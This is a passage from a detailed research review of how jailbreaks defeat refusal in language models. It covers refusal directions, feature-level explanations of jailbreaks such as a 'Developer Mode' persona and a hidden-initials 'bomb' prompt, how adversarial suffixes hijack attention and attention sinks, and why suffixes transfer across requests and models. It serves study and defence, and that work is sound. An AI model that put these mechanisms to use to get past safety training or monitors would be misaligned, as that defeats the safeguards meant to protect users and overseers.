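The surviving signals are weaker than "robust" suggests. Yin and colleagues' own figures show that attacks reduced average activity in the middle layers by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3. Switching off the heads that had become more active lowered it by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so those heads maintain only part of the remaining activity.

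The internal signals of harm that remain can still help detect attacks. A detector that reads them scored 0.976 on one set of attacks against Gemma 2B, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.270 when the model's own refusals were used as the detector.

It is less certain that the signals that survive an attack represent refusal. Yin and colleagues took their direction for Llama 3 8B from layer 12. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart at around that layer in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The surviving signals may therefore mostly represent harm.

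### Explaining one success at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) explains each successful jailbreak separately, because averages can hide differences between jailbreaks. Its method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. LOCA then looks for a small set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

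LOCA changes individual features. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream down into many directions, most of which people can roughly interpret. For token $i$ and feature direction $v$, LOCA estimates the effect of resetting the feature to its value in the refused prompt:

$$d(i,v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i} d_{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)\cdot v\big)\;\big((h_i^{o} - h_i^{j})\cdot v\big)$$

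Here $o$ and $j$ mark the original request and the jailbreak, and $h_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$. The KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities for the first token of the reply. The first factor is how fast that divergence changes as the feature changes, and the second is how far the feature has to move. LOCA makes the change that should reduce the divergence most, recalculates, and repeats up to 20 times.

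LOCA needed six to eight changes on average to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse when it made them in early layers. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, in much later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even with 20. LOCA takes its values from a real refusal of the same request, so it comes close to the test that restores only what the string had changed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues instead look for features whose removal makes a model answer a prompt it had refused.

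One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples is a jailbreak that tells Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asks how to get illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful chat requests, and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code. So the jailbreak seems to have worked partly by making the request look like a programming task.

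Restoring five feature values in layer 3 brings back the refusal, but the explanation is much less clear. One of the five features has no clear pattern, and another responds to text about newsletters and website cookies. The last change strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misread that feature. The explanations from the two layers differ, and people may be misinterpreting either one.

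LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first token matches that of the original refusal. It therefore can't explain the 10% of Llama pairs in which the refused and the successful replies began with the same word. This happens, for example, when a jailbreak gets the model to write a refusal first and then the answer.

### A hidden word, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, traces one jailbreak in even more detail. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four unrelated words and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the initials together and explain, without thinking first, how to make what they spelled. The model wrote "bomb", began to answer, and refused only when it reached a new sentence.

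The researchers built graphs showing which features contributed to a given word of the reply. When a user asks the question directly, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb. These features activate others for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal.

With the hidden word, this chain broke at the start. Separate features each promoted part of the word, and the model spelled it out without forming the concept internally. Even after the word appeared in the reply, the relevant harmful-request features were weak, with the two best candidates at about 30% and 10% of their strength for the direct question. The features for *making* a bomb became strong only after the model itself had written a phrase about making one. By then it was in the middle of a sentence, where continuing was more grammatical than breaking off. It had a chance to refuse when the sentence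 ended.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened a "make a bomb" feature just after the model wrote "bomb", which could make it refuse immediately. Strengthening more general bomb features never raised the chance of a refusal above 6%. The missing step therefore seems to have been combining "make" and "bomb", although they had to set the feature to ten times the strength it later reached naturally.

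The graphs trace only active features, so they can't explain why the refusal features stayed inactive. They also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, which affected whether it refused. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence, the model refused if they held its attention patterns fixed but kept complying if they let the patterns change.

This jailbreak worked by keeping the model from recognising the request until it had started to answer. If someone had measured activation along the refusal direction just before the reply, it would probably have been low, as it is for a harmless question. A suffix could produce the same low reading by drawing attention away from a plainly worded request.

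### Why an explanation does not name the next string

The same team soon found that explaining how a model responds to one prompt reveals little about how it will respond to similar ones. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a variant that spelled the word with spaces between the letters. They had expected its refusal rate to fall between those of the direct question and the successful jailbreak, but the model seemed to refuse it more often than the direct question.

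The graph for the variant showed no clear role for the "make a bomb" features. Chen and Lindsey therefore predicted that changing "make" to "detect" would make no difference, and the model did refuse to explain how to detect a bomb. They had used an internal explanation to make a correct prediction, but only about a small edit to a prompt they had already traced. They could not find the root cause of the refusal because the graph led back to parts of the computation that the method doesn't capture.

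The refusal direction has a similar limit, because it provides a quick way to check a candidate string but not to find one. Once a model has processed a string, calculating $\hat r \cdot x$ takes one line of arithmetic. Finding a string that gives a chosen value is much harder, because $x$ depends on every layer below it and an enormous number of strings could give the same value. Kirch and colleagues' probes also check candidate strings, and they became unreliable when the jailbreak method was new.

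An explanation also applies to only one set of weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

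These rates had an average correlation of 0.98 between two copies of the same pretrained model and 0.81 between models pretrained separately on the same text, hardly higher than the 0.78 between models pretrained on different text. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original random seed, the correlation was only 0.84. So even someone who knew the data, design, safety training and seed could not predict exactly which prompts would succeed.

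A correlation of 0.81 still means the models have a lot in common, but their differences matter when someone wants to predict which particular prompt will work. Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, 61% did so on a model pretrained separately on the same text. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on the other only 27% of the time. Larger models may behave differently, since none of these had more than about a billion parameters.

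## How trigger strings take over attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimizing each one for a single request. Some nevertheless worked on hundreds of harmful requests, while others worked on only a few. The researchers traced this difference to attention.

### Where a suffix can act

Attention in a chat model only reaches backwards, so a suffix placed after a request can't change how the model represents the request. For example, the residual stream at the word "bomb" is identical whether or not gibberish follows it. The suffix can affect the reply only through the positions after it, which are the closing tokens of the chat template and then the tokens of the answer.

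The researchers closed the first of these routes in a knockout test, where they set the attention weights from the suffix to the template tokens to zero, and the jailbreaks failed. Part of this result follows from the architecture, because the last template token then receives little information except the plain request, which the model would normally refuse. It is more informative that the jailbreaks failed even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly.

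The patching test copied the attention output from successful attempts into failed ones, which made most of them succeed. This doesn't prove on its own that the suffix was responsible, because the copied output also includes information from the request and from the template tokens themselves. The knockout test removed only the suffix's contribution, so it tests the suffix's role separately.

### The dominance score

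Blocking a route shows that it matters, but not how heavily a particular suffix uses it. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this with a dominance score. They split the attention output $Y_j$ at a template token into one part for each group of earlier tokens. If $Y_j^{(T)}$ is the part that comes from group $T$, the group's score is

$$D_j(T) = \frac{Y_j^{(T)} \cdot Y_j}{\lVert Y_j \rVert^2}.$$

Each group's score is how far its part extends in the direction of the total, as a fraction of the total's length. The scores add up to 1, and a group whose part points against the total has a negative score.

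Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0), the request (0.5, 0.5) and everything else (0.5, −0.5). The total is (4, 0), with a squared length of 16. The suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75, while the request and the remainder score 2/16 = 0.125 each. Without the suffix, the total would be (1, 0) and the request would score 0.5. So the request can contribute exactly as much as before and still see its share fall from a half to an eighth. (In a real model its contribution would usually shrink as well, because the suffix also takes some of the attention weight.)

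Any text added to a prompt takes some share of the total, so a high score means little without a comparison. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix and found that those from GCG, the gradient-guided search, dominated the template tokens unusually strongly. Among the GCG suffixes, the more universal ones tended to dominate more.

The arithmetic suggests why the two should go together. If another request contributes (0.5, −0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5), the total without the suffix changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), a turn of 45 degrees. With the suffix, it changes from (4, 0) to (4, −1), a turn of only 14 degrees. A dominant suffix makes the state at the template tokens nearly the same for every request, so if that state leads to agreement on one request, it probably will on others. The model can still stay on topic because the answer's tokens can attend to the request, whose representation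 hasn't changed.

Two further experiments make it less likely that this correlation arose only because some searches went better than others and produced suffixes that were both more dominant and more universal. When Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized suffixes for dominance as well as for the target opening, universality rose, in some cases fivefold, with no additional computation. When they suppressed the suffixes' dominance instead, the attack success rate fell by at least half, with little loss in the model's usefulness.

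According to Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of model vulnerabilities, the suppression method ranks the contributions that flow from the user's text to the template tokens by their attention scores, and shrinks the top 1% to about a tenth of their size. It works without identifying which tokens belong to a suffix. If ordinary answers hardly suffer, ordinary prompts presumably don't rely much on such concentrated contributions. But the method only halves the attacks' success rate, so either the smaller contributions are often enough together, or some suffixes also work in another way.

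### Attention sinks

It may seem odd that a few tokens can take so much from everything else in the prompt. The reason lies in how a model computes attention weights. In each head, position $j$ gives every position $i$ up to its own a score $s_{j,i}$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$A_{j,i} = \frac{e^{s_{j,i}}}{\sum_{k \le j} e^{s_{j,k}}}$$

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, one high-scoring token can take most of the attention weight. With only ten request tokens that each score 1, each gets a tenth of the weight. If a suffix token that scores 5 is added, it gets about 85%, leaving roughly 1.5% for each request token.

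Models already have tokens that attract attention like this on normal text. An attention sink, usually the first token of the text, gets a large share of the attention from later positions even though its meaning has little to do with them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that sinks develop because a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even though the head often has nothing useful to fetch. During training, the model therefore learns to put the spare weight somewhere harmless, and the first token is always available.

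The first token is also easy to recognise. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. An early MLP layer then makes a few of the numbers in the token's vector enormous. Before the next attention layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks the other numbers to nearly zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same for any first token, and many heads learn to score it highly.

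Sun and colleagues tested each token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and more than 98% developed these extreme values. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. These tokens were under-trained, and their embeddings were still close to their starting values.

Full stops and line breaks later in a text can become attention sinks. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

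To find out what sinks are for, Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives each model's sink ratio, which measures how widespread sinks are, and its perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head that responds to the current text | 6.4% | 10.1 |
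| A gate on each head with a fixed setting | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Heads that work with 8 numbers instead of 128 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| Training only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text | 13.0% | 10.1 |

A gate is an extra control that can turn down a head's output. When the gate could respond to the text, sinks nearly disappeared and the model predicted just as well. A fixed gate made little difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that models use sinks as a makeshift gate to switch off heads that aren't currently needed. The last row suggests that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, when a head should ignore distant text. The models with tiny heads also lost most of their sinks, but they predicted worse, apparently because a small head has too little room to keep the sink separate from everything else.

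Attention sinks can cause strange failures without any attacker. When a user asks a model to repeat a single word, it often drifts into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) link this failure to attention sinks. The account of the first token suggests a possible reason. A weighted average of identical lists of numbers is the same list, so in a long run of one repeated token, an early attention layer produces much the same output for each copy as it would if that copy stood alone at the start.

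Not all sinks necessarily work this way. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe a class of "secondary" sinks that behave quite differently from the first-token sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, but also found that models lacking any one of them still develop sinks. An explanation of sinks in one family of models may therefore be wrong for another.

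### Sinks inside the suffix

A 2026 workshop paper, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The 276% rise must be relative, and if the 84% drop is too, the largest increase would take a suffix that worked on 20% of requests to about 75%, and the largest decrease would take one that worked on 50% to 8%. These are the maximum effects, so the usual effect must be smaller. Still, adjusting the proposed cause moved success in both directions, and the pattern held across several models and suffix-based methods.

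The paper also links the effect to the refusal direction. The suffix sinks shift the residual stream along that direction, and these shifts add up across layers until little of the refusal signal is left.

This is a little surprising, because a normal sink is useful for absorbing spare attention while adding little of its own. A suffix sink seems to draw attention away from the request, which may deprive the heads that would otherwise detect harm of the information they need, and also to add something that lowers refusal. Arditi and colleagues saw signs of both effects in the one suffix they studied for Qwen 1.8B, which drew the important heads' attention away from the request while activity along the refusal direction fell.

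It should be possible to separate the effect of drawing attention away from the request from the effect of what the suffix itself contributes. A researcher could keep all the attention weights from a successful jailbreak but replace the suffix tokens' contributions with zeros, so that the request would still receive little attention. If the model still complied, the loss of attention alone would be enough to cause the jailbreak; if it refused, the suffix's contribution would be essential. The knockout test can't separate the two effects, because setting the attention weights to zero removes the suffix's contribution and may also return its share of the attention to the request.

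### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked at the other side of the exchange, the attention that the request loses. They added up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the request, just before the answer begins, and divided the sum with the jailbreak text by the sum without it:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{with jailbreak text}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

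They calculated this rate for every head in four open models, using 100 harmful requests. With GCG, the median rate in Gemma 2 9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Even before the search improved the suffix, it took about a fifth of the request's attention in a typical head, simply because it added text. Most of the loss came during the search, although GCG's score doesn't include attention.

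Two other attacks showed the same pattern. AutoDAN rewrites a readable template around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example conversations before it. Neither provides a convenient series of prompts that goes from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues made one by replacing random parts of the finished jailbreak text with the letter "x". They replaced all of the text, then half, a quarter, an eighth and none. As more of the real text remained, attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell.

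Hu and colleagues call attention slipping universal, but they tested only three attacks on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The masking test is also weak evidence about causes. Replacing half of a role-play template with "x" destroys both the role-play and the template's hold on attention, and either change could bring back the refusal. They also found that two existing defences, which alter parts of the user's prompt, restore some of the lost attention as they get stronger, but this evidence has the same weakness.

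Their own defence acts on attention directly. It divides the attention scores within the prompt by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, which makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. On a set of jailbreaks that had all succeeded, it produced these results:

| Model | Attack success with the defence | Answer quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5 → 78.1 |
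| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1 → 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8 → 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1 → 84.4 |

(Answer quality is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.)

Sharpening isn't a clean test of the cause, because it favours whichever tokens are already ahead and doesn't necessarily return attention to the request. If a head gives 60% of its weight to one suffix token and 40% to one request token, a temperature of 0.2 changes the split to 88% and 12%, the opposite of what the theory calls for. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the attack may then fail because the model loses track of the harmful request altogether. Some of the drop in attack success could therefore come from useless answers rather than refusals. A cleaner test would hold the request's share of attention at its normal level during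 an attack and count only the refusals.

Token Highlighter, an existing defence, did slightly better on average, with 48% of attacks succeeding compared with 51%, and it reduced answer quality less. It uses gradients to find the most influential tokens and weakens them, without changing the attention calculation. So a defence can help without intervening in attention, even if the damage shows up there.

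### Strings placed before the request

The text discussed so far takes attention away from the request, but Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, report successful jailbreaks that mostly leave it there. They used GCG to generate strings placed before the request and measured attention from the tokens of the targeted opening. In Llama 2 7B, suffixes drew more attention than the request in the later layers, as other studies had found. When the string came first, the request kept most of the attention in most layers, but the model still complied. Other models of about the same size showed the same trend.

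The one-way flow of attention could explain this. The string comes before the request, so the request's tokens can attend to it and their representations can change as a result. Later layers could then attend as usual to a request that has already been altered. Consistent with this, the early layers often gave more attention to the string than the later ones did, though not in every model. One could test the explanation by blocking the request's tokens from attending to the string and seeing whether the refusal comes back.

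If this is right, a jailbreak has to change what reaches the end of the prompt, and taking attention away from the request is only one way to do that. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend combining attention measurements with internal measurements such as the refusal direction.

The effect may begin in the early MLP layers, before attention spreads it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* traced GCG attacks through four small safety classifiers and found that the adversarial signal first forms in those layers, at the positions of the suffix tokens. Attention then carries it to the rest of the text. These classifiers belong to the BERT family, in which attention runs in both directions, so this second stage can't look quite the same in a chat model, but the first stage could. A suffix token must already have an unusual internal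 state before later positions give it an unusual amount of attention, and early MLP layers could produce that state.

### Which tokens will do it

The dominance score explains much about why one suffix works on 400 requests and another on 15. But like the refusal direction, it can only be used to check a string that someone already has. Ben-Tov and colleagues also needed a search to find their stronger suffixes. They changed what the search rewarded, but it still had to try tokens one swap at a time.

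In token-deletion tests, Mu and colleagues found that punctuation was among the least important parts of jailbreak suffixes. This suggests that the suffixes do not rely on the most familiar mid-text sinks, which are full stops and other separators. Their sinks are probably tokens that attract attention only alongside the particular tokens around them. That would fit the fragility of optimised strings, where replacing almost any token does some damage, and it would make a list of dangerous tokens nearly useless.

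Unlike the attention studies, the classifier study used the mechanism it found to create new adversarial strings without another token-by-token search. Separate searches had kept activating the same few neurons, so the researchers could work out what those neurons respond to and write readable adversarial text on that basis. However, they needed the earlier searches to find the neurons, and fooling a small classifier is easier than getting a chat model to write a whole harmful answer.

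Most of this evidence comes from small models released in 2023 and 2024. The suffix study mainly uses Gemma 2 2B, and Promptfoo lists Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, among its other models. The 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports a related effect in newer reasoning models, where long stretches of harmless reasoning move attention away from the harmful words and weaken the internal safety signals. That attack uses readable text, so it is weak evidence about gibberish.

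Newer model designs could provide a better test than larger models. If suffixes work by exploiting sinks, then a chat model with gates that respond to the text, which leave it with hardly any sinks, should be harder to break with a suffix than an otherwise identical model without the gates. Sun and colleagues have already trained such pairs of models, though only to predict text. Giving both models the same safety training and running the same suffix search on each would show whether removing the sinks protects the model or whether the search still finds suffixes that dominate the last few tokens in another way.

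## Why a string found for one request or model works on others

When a trigger string found on one network also works on another, the two networks must have something in common that the string acts on. If the string worked only because of an accident in the first network's weights, it should fail on any other. Likewise, a suffix found for one question that also works on forty others can't depend much on the wording of the first.

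Researchers who study image classifiers found both kinds of transfer early. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single faint pattern that made a classifier mislabel most of the images they added it to. They took such patterns as a sign that different parts of a classifier's boundary between classes are geometrically related. The patterns also worked well on other networks.

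The similarity between two models may be fairly superficial, though. Chat models often share a tokeniser, a base model or a set of training conversations, and an accidental flaw in any of these would also carry over, as happened with "SolidGoldMagikarp" in models that reuse GPT-2's vocabulary.

### How often suffixes transfer

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported suffixes that worked on many requests and on models not used in the search, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people concluded that a suffix made on one open model would work on almost any chat model.

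Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They ran GCG on the same three groups of source models as the original study, all versions of Vicuna or Guanaco, and made three suffixes for each group. They measured the effect of a suffix as

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big),$$

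so that a suffix gets no credit for requests the model would have answered anyway.

The suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT 7B, and those made only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco 7B. For Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average effect was zero. This measure can't be negative, so none of the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers in those three models.

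The developers of the three resistant models had used preference optimisation, which trains a model to be more likely to give the better of two answers. Many of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues trained one such imitator on answers from Llama 2 Chat. It learned to refuse like Llama 2, giving harmful answers to just 0.2% of plain requests, but it was easier to attack. Suffixes optimised on it started working within the first few steps of the search.

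The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The journal version, more mildly titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

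Some suffixes that fail on a second model barely worked on the model they were made on. Three suffixes made on Llama 2 13B raised its jailbreak rate on 25 requests by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of them never worked, so the third must have worked on about three requests. When suffixes like these also fail on Llama 2 7B, the most likely reason is that they were weak to begin with, rather than that they failed to transfer.

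### Three measurements for each request and suffix

In 2026, Ball and colleagues published the largest study of which suffixes transfer, and to which requests. They used four chat models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they generated 10,000 suffixes by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, with a different random seed each time. They then analysed how each suffix did on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, a total of 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

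For every combination, Ball and colleagues took three measurements from the residual stream at the end of the user's instruction. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a_i$ the state for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the state for the same request with suffix $j$. The refusal connectivity of the request is how much of the refusal direction it activates without any suffix:

$$c_i = a_i \cdot v$$

The suffix push is how much of that the suffix removes:

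$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the state in all other directions. If $a^{\perp}$ is what is left of a state after subtracting its part along $v$, then

$$\delta_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}^{\perp} - a_i^{\perp} \rVert.$$

Suppose a state had only three numbers and the refusal direction was (1, 0, 0). A request with the state (5, 2, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 5. If a suffix changes the state to (1, 5, 5), its push is 5 − 1 = 4. The other two numbers change by 3 and 4, so the orthogonal shift is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A suffix that changed the state to (4, 2, 1) instead would have a push of 1 and no orthogonal shift.

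### Which measurements predict success

For each model, Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability that the suffix works. The table shows the weights from regressions that include all three measurements. Each weight is the change in the log-odds of success when that measurement rises by one standard deviation. The last column is the share of the variation in success that the measurements account for.

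| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

All of these weights are statistically significant except the one for connectivity in Llama 3.2. Push has the largest weight in every model but Vicuna. In Qwen, the fitted chance of success for an average combination is about 3%, and it rises to about 39% if the push is one standard deviation higher. In Llama 2, the same increase raises the chance from 0.06% to 2%, so even a strong push usually fails.

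On its own, the orthogonal shift correlated with success in all four models, but when the other measurements are included, its weight is small, and in two of the models it is negative. This is probably because suffixes that push hard against refusal also move the state in other directions, so the shift correlates with success even if it contributes little to it.

Refusal connectivity does the opposite. On its own it predicted success only in Vicuna, but it matters in three models once the regression includes push. This is because connectivity minus push is the refusal component that remains with the suffix attached, so for a given push, a request that starts with more refusal ends with more. The regression therefore largely shows that these models comply when little of the refusal direction is left. This usefully confirms an account that Arditi and colleagues had checked on a single suffix.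 But the measurements come from the same model, request and suffix whose success they are supposed to predict, so someone who had only tried the suffix on another request wouldn't have them.

Vicuna's very large weight for connectivity may be partly an artefact. The regression includes all 100 requests, and Vicuna answers some of them even without a suffix. Those requests probably have low connectivity and would count as successes for almost any suffix.

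A suffix made for one request, such as a question about fraud, is only slightly more likely to work on another request if the two are similar in meaning. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity with the model's own internal states and with a separate program for comparing sentences. The first measure explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and the second at most 0.6%. Success depended far more on the particular request and the particular suffix than on how similar the two requests were. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes that work on more requests tend to dominate the end of the prompt.

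### Suffixes that fail at home

Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had made them for but worked on others. This makes much more sense if a suffix is a push against refusal, which varies in strength between requests, than if it is a coded answer to one request. In the three-number example, suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above zero. A push of 4 lowers the original request's component from 5 to 1, so the model still refuses. The same push lowers another request's component from 3 to −1, so the suffix works.

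The search method also contributes to this. GCG scores a suffix by how likely it makes one particular opening, not by how much it lowers refusal. A search can therefore produce a suffix that is quite good at lowering refusal in general, even though the target opening is still too unlikely.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 also worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. The two models weren't equally hard targets, so the difference doesn't by itself support the explanation this description suggests, that a suffix strong enough for a well-defended model is more than strong enough for a weaker one.

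Of the four models, Qwen was the easiest to break with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 was the hardest, so the whole asymmetry could be due to differences between the targets. Testing suffixes from several source models on one target would distinguish between the two explanations.

The model a string was made on may also affect how well it transfers. Evil twins made on the largest Pythia model transferred better than those made on the smallest. Better defences can't explain the difference, because Pythia has no safety training.

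### Changing the measurements on purpose

A regression can't show that a larger push causes transfer, so Ball and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, they had a model rephrase each request ten times without changing its meaning. Versions with higher refusal connectivity were only slightly harder to break. The correlation was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in Qwen and about 3% in Llama 3.2.

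The second experiment changed the search to reward suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, but two of the others lowered it. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, again with the best of six settings.

Both experiments came out in the predicted direction, so the measured quantities affect transfer and don't just correlate with it. But the effects are small, and picking the best of six settings makes them look larger than they are. The experiments also used Llama 3.2, the model where the three measurements explained the least, so Llama 2 or Qwen might show larger effects. A sharper test would take a suffix that transfers to many requests, put back only the refusal component it removed from each one, and count how many refusals return.

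### Models that represent text alike

None of this explains why models from different developers react to the same string. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) propose in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that jailbreaks transfer because the models represent text in similar ways. They described the experiments earlier in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025).

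The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The strength of a jailbreak on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest score.

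To compare two models, they used 10,000 ordinary instructions with nothing harmful in them. For each instruction, they found the 100 others whose internal states were closest to it in the first model, and did the same in the second. Treating each such link between two instructions as an item in a set $G$, the similarity of the models is

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|},$$

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If the two lists of 100 neighbours typically have 50 in common, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure works for models of different sizes and with different tokenisers, because it only asks which instructions lie near each other.

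Angell and colleagues then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, while transfer between dissimilar models varied a lot. In a seminar, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six make only 15 pairs, and three of the six are closely related 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

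Someone at the seminar objected that a model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would have almost the same internal states for ordinary text, yet refuse very different things. Angell replied that ordinary prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with transfer anyway is a stronger result. That is a fair reply, but the objection still shows that similarity on ordinary text can't be enough for transfer.

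To test whether similarity between models makes jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more alike. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to ordinary instructions. The student never saw how the teacher responds to harmful requests. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the number of entries shared by the two models' lists of 100 neighbours rose from about 44 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after this training.

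This may also explain the best-known transfer result from 2023, in which suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on GPT models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it had already learned from the outputs of that model family.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, but training a student changes more than its similarity to the teacher. The comparison includes only jailbreaks that were strong on the student at the time. If training made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that remained would be stronger in general, and would work better on the teacher for that reason alone. A simple control would be to train a second copy of the student on answers from an unrelated model.

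### Whether this covers unreadable suffixes

Nearly all the jailbreaks in the large comparison were readable text or simple encodings. Only two of the 33 kinds, covering 626 of the 10,329 prompts, were GCG suffixes. Both were fixed strings from earlier work on transfer, so they are hardly a fair sample of what GCG produces.

In the comparison, jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language jailbreaks act on what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often because a model that can't decode the request can't give a harmful answer to it. If the first explanation is right, unreadable suffixes might transfer badly too, because they may also depend on one model's quirks.

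There is some direct evidence that GCG suffixes can transfer better when models are more similar. Angell and colleagues also ran GCG on the three students, before and after the training that made them more like their teachers. The suffixes made afterwards always transferred better. But the searches were optimized for a whole answer rather than just an agreeable opening, so these suffixes may have carried more content than ordinary ones, as suffixes seem to have done in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on answer style.

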